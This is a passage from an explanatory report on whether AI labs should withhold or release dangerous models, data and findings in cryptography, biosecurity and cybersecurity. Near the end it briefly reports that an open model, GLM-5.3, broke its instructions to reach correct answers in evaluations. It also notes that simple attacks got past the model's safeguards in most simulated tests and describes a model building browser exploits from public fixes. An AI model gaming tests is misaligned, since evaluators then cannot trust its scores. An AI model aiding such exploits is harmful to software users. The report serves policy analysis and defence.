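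CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains why publishing was fairly safe. The attack exploits lattices built from repeated blocks. Enlarging each block to gain security would increase an attacker's work much more slowly than experts had believed. But the standards keep the block size fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more blocks. The attack would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. Existing attacks need fewer operations but are still infeasible.

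*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic likewise saw no real-world risk to current security. On 3 December the US standards agency NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. The cryptographers could still act on the finding. They expected someone to improve the attack, so they advised users to choose the highest security level they could and asked for additional standards based on different mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also urged laboratories to publish their failures, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had spent. Such reports help defenders learn what they can rely on and give attackers little beyond a hint about what not to try.

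A second set of discoveries stayed secret. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The next day Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters of a new and valid discovery "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published work, but he would not name the algorithms (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

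Withholding is easier to defend here than for the lattice results. People are using these encryption systems now, and replacing them across banks, websites and government offices takes years, even though better methods exist. An attacker who learned the details could also read old intercepted and stored messages, which no later repair would prevent.

Secrecy also has drawbacks in this case. Independent cryptographers cannot check the discovery, and most users don't know whether they rely on an affected algorithm. Hostile governments also learn from the announcement that a weakness exists, which is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. If an AI model found the weakness, another laboratory's model may soon find it too, so secrecy is probably most useful if officials use the time to move people off the weak systems.

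### Who gets to decide

The most common complaint against withholding is that laboratories appoint themselves gatekeepers and then profit from that role. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. OpenAI had cited both safety and competition for its secrecy about GPT-4, and Sutskever's admission that competition mattered more gives the complaint some support. In April 2026, Anthropic alone chose who would get a head start on finding flaws in everyone else's software.

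Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from competition, but said that this had "never been my goal". His opposition to the ban is better evidence of this than his denial, because a company that only wanted protection would have had reason to support it. In limiting the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also gave up general sales for two months and offered $100 million in free use, though it gained a great deal of publicity and the goodwill of important customers.

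One reply, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that a company that publishes weights also decides for everybody, including people who would bear the harm without ever using the model, and that no later government can reverse the decision. If it is wrong for one laboratory to decide alone to withhold a model from the public, it is hard to see why one laboratory may decide alone to release a model to everyone, including criminals.

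Some researchers suggested early on that laboratories should not make the decision themselves. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that biology and computer security have specialist bodies and settled procedures for handling dangerous material. Similar arrangements in AI, they argued, would prevent laboratories from using the risk of misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves". When OpenAI closed GPT-4, Whittlestone thought its safety reasons were good but that independent third parties should have a larger say in such decisions.

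The two sets of encryption findings show how much depends on who the third party is. The cryptographers who assessed the lattice results published their reasoning, so other experts can dispute it. The discoveries about encryption in current use went to intelligence agencies, which protect their own country's secrets but also read other countries'. Such an agency may have a reason to keep a weakness secret for longer than the encryption's users would want.

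## The view that access should widen by degrees

A laboratory with a dangerous discovery has options besides publishing it or handing it to an intelligence agency. People who think access should widen by degrees begin by asking why people want openness. Scientists want to check one another's results, and developers want to reuse code, data and models in their own work. Most other people want only the benefits, such as new medicines or safer software. Publishing everything serves all these purposes, but each can often be served by releasing less.

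A few competent scientists can check a result if they see all of it. A developer can often adapt a model without having the weights, through a service that accepts extra training data. Someone who only wants an answer from a model gains little from weights too large to run on their computer. If most people can get what they need without the dangerous weights, the case for publishing them depends on the remaining benefits, which may be small.

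Starting with a small group also leaves time to learn, which was the purpose of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Someone can accept this approach and still believe that knowledge should circulate, since it requires only a delay and some paperwork for a small part of what scientists produce. The plan to share the H5N1 bird flu papers with vetted scientists failed in 2012 because nobody had built a system for doing so, and the approach depends heavily on whether anyone can build one.

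### One finding, shared in tiers

Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests so that nobody can buy the genes for a dangerous toxin or virus. In a project that began in late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening missed. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers modelled their response on coordinated disclosure in computer security. They worked privately with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published only after the industry had widely adopted fixes.

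Bruce Wittmann, one of the researchers, recalled in a Microsoft podcast that all the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two, and that the team wrote its paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what the paper should include and how to release it.

Some experts told the team that nobody could build defences without the details, while others said the details should never come out. The team posted a preprint in December 2024 that left many of them out. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the journal *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wasn't surprised, because the team was trying to keep the wrong people from reproducing it.

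Before the paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, the authors restored much of the missing information. For each item, they asked whether publishing it would help an attacker who already had the public tools. They sorted the items that still worried them into three tiers. The lowest contains the altered protein sequences, the next adds a record of which ones the screening caught, and the highest contains the team's software.

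The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds this material. Applicants tell it who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most people with an affiliation and a reason should get access, and that anyone the committee rejects will receive a list of reasons and can dispute them.

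Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, an arrangement modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. The rules let IBBIS declassify material when the risk subsides, and provide for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

The scheme solves two problems that defeated the H5N1 plan, because an organisation agreed to run it and it had funding from the start. But Microsoft had an easier case, since the screening companies could patch the weakness, making the material less dangerous by the time the paper came out, and few university laboratories could afford to endow a non-profit. Alexanian was speaking as the scheme began, so she could describe how the committee should treat applicants but not how it has treated them. She and Wittmann hoped that the next team would be faster with an example to follow.

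### Open models with something held back

Developers of open models can also hold something back by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all forms of life, but its developers deliberately left out viruses that can infect human cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this weakened the model's performance on human viruses. That was presumably the aim, though people who study those viruses for good reasons lose the same abilities.

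Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did something similar with a language model in *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering experiment described earlier. EleutherAI's participation was consistent with its support for openness, because it can publish a filtered model with fewer worries. Users can partly undo such exclusions by supplying the missing material later.

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested how dangerous others could make gpt-oss before releasing it. Researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high capability. They might slightly increase what people could already do in biology with open models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

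This is a better test than asking a model dangerous questions and counting how often it refuses, since an attacker would remove the refusals. But it shows only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve with the methods they had in 2025, and someone with better methods in 2027 can apply them to the same weights.

The American company Thinking Machines Lab argued most directly for widening access in steps in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which explained why it had released its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company wrote that a safe release depends both on the model and on how ready everyone else is to defend against misuse. If they aren't ready, a developer can start with a monitored service, offer fine-tuning on its own machines or give access to vetted defenders. At each step it should choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The company wrote that defenders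 learn by working with capable models, but admitted that every step also gives access to more people who might misuse them. It thought the steps would have to be quick, because AI improves so fast that lessons learned slowly go out of date.

Thinking Machines ran its own tests on Inkling, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find out the worst they could do. It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing danger easier to exploit, for example because people can customise it. It concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

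Inkling wasn't a hard test of the plan. Thinking Machines acknowledged that its models were not the most capable available, and it has yet to show what it would do with one far ahead of every other open model. Thinking Machines and OpenAI also judged their models partly by marginal risk, which can add up over a series of releases.

### Five levels for new data

The developers of Evo 2 had to decide for themselves which viruses to leave out of its training data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said developers lack expert guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have the data but objects to posting it "where no one can track who downloads it".

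Pannu and others have proposed a way to do this. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, presented five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Science* in February. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, give the details. The levels depend on how much a set of data could teach an AI model about making viruses more dangerous:

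| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of concern, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users who go through managed access, with a log of what they do |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users who have proved their identity |
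| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Users with approval for what they plan to do |
| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural forms | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system like those that already hold patient records. They would send their programs to the data, and only results that pass a check would leave the system. The weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside too.

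The levels would apply only to new data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, explained in an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, that removing existing data from the internet would probably fail and could harm public health systems that rely on it. Most of the data that future biological models will need does not exist yet, so rules for new data could achieve a lot, though how much depends on whether models need the data those rules restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already work using simpler data than the higher levels protect, and that they would have to revise the levels if this approach works well enough.

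A new Pathogen Data Board would write rules for classifying data. Scientists would classify their data under these rules before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. Unlike most earlier American rules on risky research, these would also bind private companies.

Restricting some data could allow developers to be more open with their models. If attackers can't easily get the data that would make an open biological model dangerous, its developer has less reason to keep the weights private. This is a fairly good trade-off for someone who cares about open models, because restricting a small amount of data allows many models to be open. The restrictions would keep working only if every country with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules, since data published in one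 country soon becomes available in the others.

More than 100 researchers signed a statement endorsing data controls after a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar. Yassif, one of the signatories, describes the statement as a call for a wide range of safeguards. It shows considerable support for controlling some data, but it doesn't show that all the signatories want these five levels.

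### Four levels for biological AI tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by NTI in January 2026, draws on six case studies and interviews with 15 experts to sort tools into four levels of risk. Under this plan, anyone may download a level 1 tool. Level 2 users must show a link to a suitable institution or group, for which a university email address could be enough. Level 3 users must also give a reason for wanting the tool and pass a stricter identity check, such as a video call. Level 4 requires a specific project, which the developer might confirm from grant documents or by contacting a colleague.

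People who use a tool only through the developer's service face the checks for the level below, because the developer can watch for misuse and keep the safeguards in place. A service can also reach more people than a download. A biologist who can't program or has no powerful computer gets little from published weights, but could use the same model through a simple website. Carter and Butchello conclude that a model's openness is different from its accessibility. This supports the case for graded access, because people who get only the service may be better off than they would be with the weights.

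Google DeepMind already gives different users different levels of access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it through a service, and users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. The arrangement presumably also protects Google's business, so it is weak evidence that companies will restrict access for safety alone.

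NTI's plan would restrict some models that scientists are used to downloading freely. Carter and Butchello assign level 2 to broad models of genes or proteins whose designs nobody has tested in a laboratory. Evo 2 seems to belong at level 2 or higher, so people would have to identify themselves before downloading its weights. Such cases are open to argument because there is no settled way to assign the levels and few developers have the resources for a full risk assessment. Yassif wrote that NTI would next define the levels more clearly and help build a platform to show how managed access works.

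### Who gets turned away

All these schemes give somebody the power to refuse access, and American scientists have already had problems with that kind of power. Committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decide who may use certain human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months over a request, that appealing is difficult or impossible, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions and of refusals aimed at unpopular research.

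They want an independent board partly because the NIH pays for much of the research it would otherwise be judging, a conflict that also troubled some of the H5N1 reviewers. But Congress would have to create the board, and if it is slow, they would let the NIH write the first rules. The conflict would then remain for as long as those rules last.

A right of appeal doesn't help scientists who are afraid to apply. One person told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others said that researchers abroad might avoid a platform run by the American government. A non-profit such as IBBIS is probably a better host for that reason.

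Checks on affiliation also favour people at rich, established institutions. A good virologist at a new institute in a poorer country may have few publications and an employer the committee has never heard of. Carter and Butchello's interviewees suggested flexible rules, free or cheap access, and human reviewers instead of automatic checks. A hosted service would help this virologist more than most people because it comes with computing power. However, the host could cut her off, perhaps during an epidemic, whereas she could keep using a downloaded copy. That is a strong reason to let her download tools at the lower levels after a light check.

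Delay could do the most damage at the start of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

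The post praises the five levels but calls for an exception that doesn't need a committee's approval. Governments could lift the restrictions automatically whenever a new virus starts to infect people. That would make the data public just when the virus is most worrying. An automatic exception still seems better than a panel, because delaying vaccines would almost certainly cause deaths, whereas misuse of the data is only possible.

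Graded access also makes it harder to check a result independently. A scientist who doubts Microsoft's finding can repeat the work only if IBBIS grants access to the sequences and software, and the confidentiality agreement may then prevent the scientist from publishing the details that would convince other people. This matters less for Microsoft's finding than for a disputed one, because the companies that patched their systems had good reason to check that the weakness was real.

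Most scientific journals and many funders expect authors to make data and tools openly available. Carter and Butchello heard from several people who had negotiated with publishers over what to withhold. *Science* has now accepted a tiered scheme, which Microsoft believes is a first for a leading journal. Other journals could do the same while requiring that their own reviewers see everything, which would preserve at least one independent check on each paper.

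Vetted users can leak what they receive, as somebody did with Meta's first LLaMA model. Secure research environments reduce this risk because the data never leaves them, though they make the work slower and more expensive. Wittmann thinks that controls on models aren't enough, since a tool that designs useful proteins can also design harmful ones. He wants several lines of defence, including DNA screening, so that no single control has to stop everyone who seeks to do harm.

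Cost may limit these schemes more than any argument about principle does. A small organisation with material much like Microsoft's told Carter and Butchello that it expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly pay legal fees. Many academic developers have no budget for this, and their staff change often. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap hosting for developers who manage access properly. Without that help, a small laboratory may only be able to afford to upload everything or share nothing.

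## Whether withholding delays misuse and whether release helps defenders

Identity checks, review committees and staged releases are worthwhile only if they delay attackers' access to a dangerous capability for long enough to matter. Many arguments for open release depend on the claim that defenders benefit more from a published model than attackers do. People who disagree about freedom, or about who should decide, can still test both claims. By late 2026 there was some evidence on each, but not enough to settle either.

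### What secrecy cost the people who copied GPT-3

OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release the training code, data or weights. A researcher who compared nine models of this kind later estimated how much OpenAI's choices had helped or slowed developers of similar models. The researcher gave each estimate as a range and was 90% confident that it contained the true figure.

| What OpenAI did | Estimated effect | 90% range |
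|---|---|---|
| Published its training settings | Saved 8% of the computing cost of a copy, about $440,000 | 1% to 20%, or $68,000 to $1.6 million |
| Published its training settings | EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B two weeks sooner | Nothing to six weeks |
| Kept its training code | EleutherAI finished two months later | One to six months |
| Kept its training code | Meta finished OPT-175B two weeks later | One to six weeks |
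| Kept its data | EleutherAI finished four weeks later | One to ten weeks |

These estimates are one person's informed guesses, but the pattern is plausible. Meta had plenty of experienced engineers who could write the missing code, while EleutherAI relied mostly on part-time volunteers. The same secrecy delayed the volunteers about four times as long as it delayed the company. Withholding is therefore much more useful against amateurs than against people who work for a government.

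EleutherAI claimed that the paper did more than 99% of the damage. The researcher's estimates suggest that the published settings saved EleutherAI only a couple of weeks. The paper may have helped more by showing how well a bigger model would work, but the researcher did not estimate that effect.

Withholding the weights had a larger effect than withholding the code. Models comparable to GPT-3 that anyone could download arrived more than two years after OpenAI announced it in 2020. If OpenAI had published the weights then, people could have used GPT-3 immediately.

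### How far behind open models are now

The wait for open models to match closed ones is now much shorter. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at cyber tasks. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the lag was six to ten months in tests AISI ran between January and September 2025. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of six months to a year for AI in general, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

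It is less certain that the gap is shrinking. AISI's 2025 figure comes from internal tests, and AISI has not published a breakdown by model. Its tests of long attacks cover only a few simulated networks.

All these figures compare models' release dates, which can differ a good deal from the dates when particular people can use them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A small hospital can download the weights but can't do much with them on its own computers. It could rent the model from a hosting company, but it would then have to send its data to that company.

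Open models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates exclude the attacker's time and any other equipment. Still, an attacker who waits six months for an open model may be able to afford many more attempts.

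### Whose access withholding delays

Only some people can get around a restriction, and a single figure for the gap does not show this. Commey modeled this difference mathematically, using a laboratory that already has a dangerous AI model and three groups that might use it.

If a laboratory withholds its model, skilled attackers, such as state agencies or organised criminals, look for another way to get similar capabilities. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through a middleman or download a rival's model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are many different organisations and software maintainers, who often lack the skilled attackers' means of finding an alternative.

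Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute from one moment to the next. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Releasing the model raises that chance to 100% immediately, so release adds e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year they give the following results, if opportunistic attackers find nothing by themselves:

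| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | No end in sight | About 0% | About 100 percentage points |

Release helps defenders more than it helps skilled attackers here because more of the attackers would have found a substitute anyway. Commey proves that this holds whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do and the model is equally useful to both. If defenders find substitutes faster, release helps attackers more. With an average wait of five years for attackers and eight months for defenders, release adds 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. A laboratory that quickly gives many defenders vetted access moves closer to the case where defenders are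 faster, which weakens the argument that it must publish the weights to help them.

Opportunistic attackers gain the most from release, so the benefit of withholding depends largely on how many there are and how much harm each could do. Safeguards on an open model may stop some of them, even though a skilled attacker can remove the safeguards. Withholding makes the most sense when opportunistic attackers are the main danger and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes.

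Commey also compared four complete policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the assumptions to illustrate the possibilities rather than from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Permanently controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases with a wider range of assumptions and 7.7% with a narrower one. Users must also enter their own estimate of the harm a catastrophe would cause, so the calculation can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about how bad or how likely one would be.

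The assumption that each group finds its substitute independently fits recent events badly, because a rival's open release supplies every group at once. Skilled attackers, casual attackers and defenders all get the rival's model on the same day, and from then on the first laboratory's decision to withhold no longer protects anyone from that capability.

### When a rival releases an equal model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted access to it. In mid-August the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai at first gave it only to trusted partners, along with a service that scans code for flaws. By late September the weights were public. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*,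 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

Anthropic's restraint could therefore keep this capability from attackers for about five months at most. Once two or more developers can build a model, attackers only have to wait for the least cautious one to publish. A developer has even less reason to withhold a model that is no better than one people can already download, because doing so delays hardly anyone. But if every developer expects another to publish first, each has an excuse not to wait, even if they would all prefer that nobody published.

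The gap also depends on what the leading laboratory does. Rivals can catch up by training their models on a leading model's answers, which is harder while only a few vetted organisations can use it. Withholding a model may therefore delay rivals' imitations as well as access to the original, though nobody has measured by how much.

A delay of a few months is useful if defenders can finish their work in that time. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes. Suppose a laboratory plans to publish after five months, and skilled attackers would take five months on average to find a substitute. If defenders need one month on average, they have an 83% chance of finishing in time. If they need two years on average, the chance is only 12%. Patching a browser is more like the first case, and developing and distributing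 a vaccine may be more like the second.

Fasano and colleagues say that defenders used Anthropic's restricted release to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. That suggests the months of head start were useful, but a better measure would be the number of patches that reached users before GLM-5.3 became public.

To find out how much withholding delays misuse, investigators would need to record which model attackers used, when they first used it and how they got it. If most were using resold access to closed models, withholding weights would make little difference until companies stopped the resale. If most began using a capability only after an open release, withholding it had delayed them. The records would need to separate state agencies from ordinary criminals, since one group may already have had a substitute that the other lacked.

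### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more varies between fields. In their account, it depends mainly on whether an adequate defence exists, how quickly defenders can put it in place, and whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway.

Programmers can fix most software flaws, but open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. This delay is now more of a problem because finding a flaw this way no longer takes an expert.

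In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and four colleagues at Epoch report testing the open model GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. They gave the model one version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on that version's release date. The model picked out the security fixes by itself and used them to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

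The attack worked on all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). A Russian report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability in Firefox 159 after Epoch warned it. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, even though Epoch spent about $100,000 trying.

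These results make the speed of a fix more important than it was when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. If a fix is in public code for two weeks before it reaches users, attackers with a good model have two weeks to use it against them. Mozilla and other projects could shorten that time without any change to the rules on open weights. But the test does not show that criminals had done this, and an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

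The third point, what attackers already know, now favours publication more often. If several models can find the same flaw, keeping it secret protects people for less time. This is a reason to issue patches and warnings quickly, but a weaker reason to release a stronger model, since that model may find flaws that attackers could not find on their own.

Biology looks worse on the first two points because a vaccine can take years to reach everyone, as Amodei has warned. But much depends on the finding. The published COVID-19 genome helped companies design vaccines against a virus that was already spreading. The flaw Microsoft found in DNA screening was a biology problem, but software could fix it, and the industry had widely adopted the fix before the researchers published. A method for making a rare virus more contagious would give attackers something new and leave the people at risk without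 a quick defence.

In biology, it is hard to judge what attackers already know because people who know how to do harm rarely want to. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* observes that many virus researchers know how to make a bioweapon, but that their long training also instils an ethical code. An AI model could give the skill to someone without that training, so information is not safe to release to everyone just because experts already know it.

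Zhang reports that in OpenAI's tests, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed model o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open models scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These results support OpenAI's view that one more open model would add little to what people already had in 2025. But answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than repeating the experiment until it works, so a high score may overstate how much a beginner could do with the model's help.

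### Defenders with access and defenders without

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in is a clear case of open weights helping a defender. After closed models refused to help, its staff used GLM-5.2, an open model, to finish analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. Running the model on their own machines also kept evidence and stolen passwords away from outside companies.

Commey points out that nobody ran a matched comparison, so it is unclear how much longer the work would have taken without GLM-5.2 or how often such refusals happen. Companies could also help the next organisation in this position by giving identified emergency teams a less restricted service, or by lending them a model to keep ready on their own machines. Both would need work in advance, whereas Hugging Face could download an open model when it needed one.

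The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes a broader case for access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before anyone attacks it. He adds that AI tools for tricking people into giving away passwords had been available for several years without transforming crime. He wants companies with closed models to offer strong hacking capabilities widely while watching for abuse, and American laboratories to publish more model weights.

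Most of this argument supports the monitored service better than open weights. Saxe thinks attackers avoid closed models because companies monitor use and block attackers, and that an open model with its safeguards removed can be more useful to an attacker than a closed one. He still favors publishing weights, partly because he thinks it would be risky for American laboratories to leave the market for open models to others. That may be a good reason, but it is separate from the claim that open weights help defenders more.

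Defenders also have to put the models to use. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon expected attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. An attacker can let a model experiment on somebody else's network and move on if it fails, but a hospital that lets a model change its own network has to worry about the model making a mistake.

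### The autumn of 2026

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

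Anthropic sells a competing product, so the government's ranking is useful support. The result on safeguards matters mostly for casual attackers, since a skilled attacker could train the refusals away whatever Z.ai had done. The result suggests that Z.ai did little to stop casual attackers, who gain most from release.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, which tests AI models, saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks but also break its instructions in other evaluations. If a model gets an answer by breaking a test's rules, its score may not show the skill the test was meant to measure. Epoch's Firefox attack is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it succeeds only if the web page reads the visitor's files.

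In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. When he wrote, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of unusual harm. He was answering people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview.

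By the end of the month, Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He still thinks that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that people will cope, if imperfectly.

Lambert's comparison would be inconclusive even if the autumn had been perfectly calm. Defenders had spent five months finding and fixing flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived, so a quiet September can't show that an open release in April would have been harmless. In April, attackers would have been attacking software that nobody had yet checked with such a model. A quiet September also can't show that Anthropic's restraint prevented a disaster, because attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the new tools.

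Several serious flaws in widely used software came to light in October. The best known were two in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, and the PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no large-scale attacks.

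The PHP episode is weak evidence about open weights. The researchers used models from two companies that mainly sell closed ones, so keeping weights private would not have prevented the discovery or the leak. Open models might have helped attackers turn the leaked details into exploits, but the reports don't establish that they did. The episode does show that coordinated disclosure can fail through gossip alone, and that defenders may then have days instead of months to respond.

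The clearest sign of rising misuse came on 24 November, when Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" together with programs, originally written for security testing, that let an AI model carry out an attack by itself. In late September, Martin had reported record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks.

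The agency thought the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and without getting tired, but had not learned to do anything new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, at least for now. This fits Lambert's description of an acceleration better than it fits predictions of disaster. But faster and cheaper attacks hurt organisations that were once too unimportant for skilled attackers to bother with.

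GLM-5.3 may have contributed, since its weights became public at about the time the rise began, but the evidence doesn't show how many of these attacks would have happened without open weights. The agency cited both open models and resold access to closed ones, so some attackers evidently had another way to get a model. They could also have used older open models, which nobody could have withdrawn by then. However, a company can cut off a reseller once it notices the abuse, while it can't revoke access to a model that has been downloaded. Without open weights, some attacks would probably still have gone ahead, and some would have been slower, more expensive or easier to stop.

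Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one of them may be able to do the same by the middle of 2027, so defenders have roughly until then to prepare.

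### What would settle the question about defence

To test whether early access to a strong model helps defenders, researchers could compare similar software projects whose maintainers did and did not have it. If the projects with early access suffered fewer successful attacks after an equally capable open model appeared, the head start worked. The laboratory would have to avoid choosing only the best-run projects, or early access would look more effective than it was. This would be a better test than counting attacks before and after an open release, because new models, attack tools and patches tend to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

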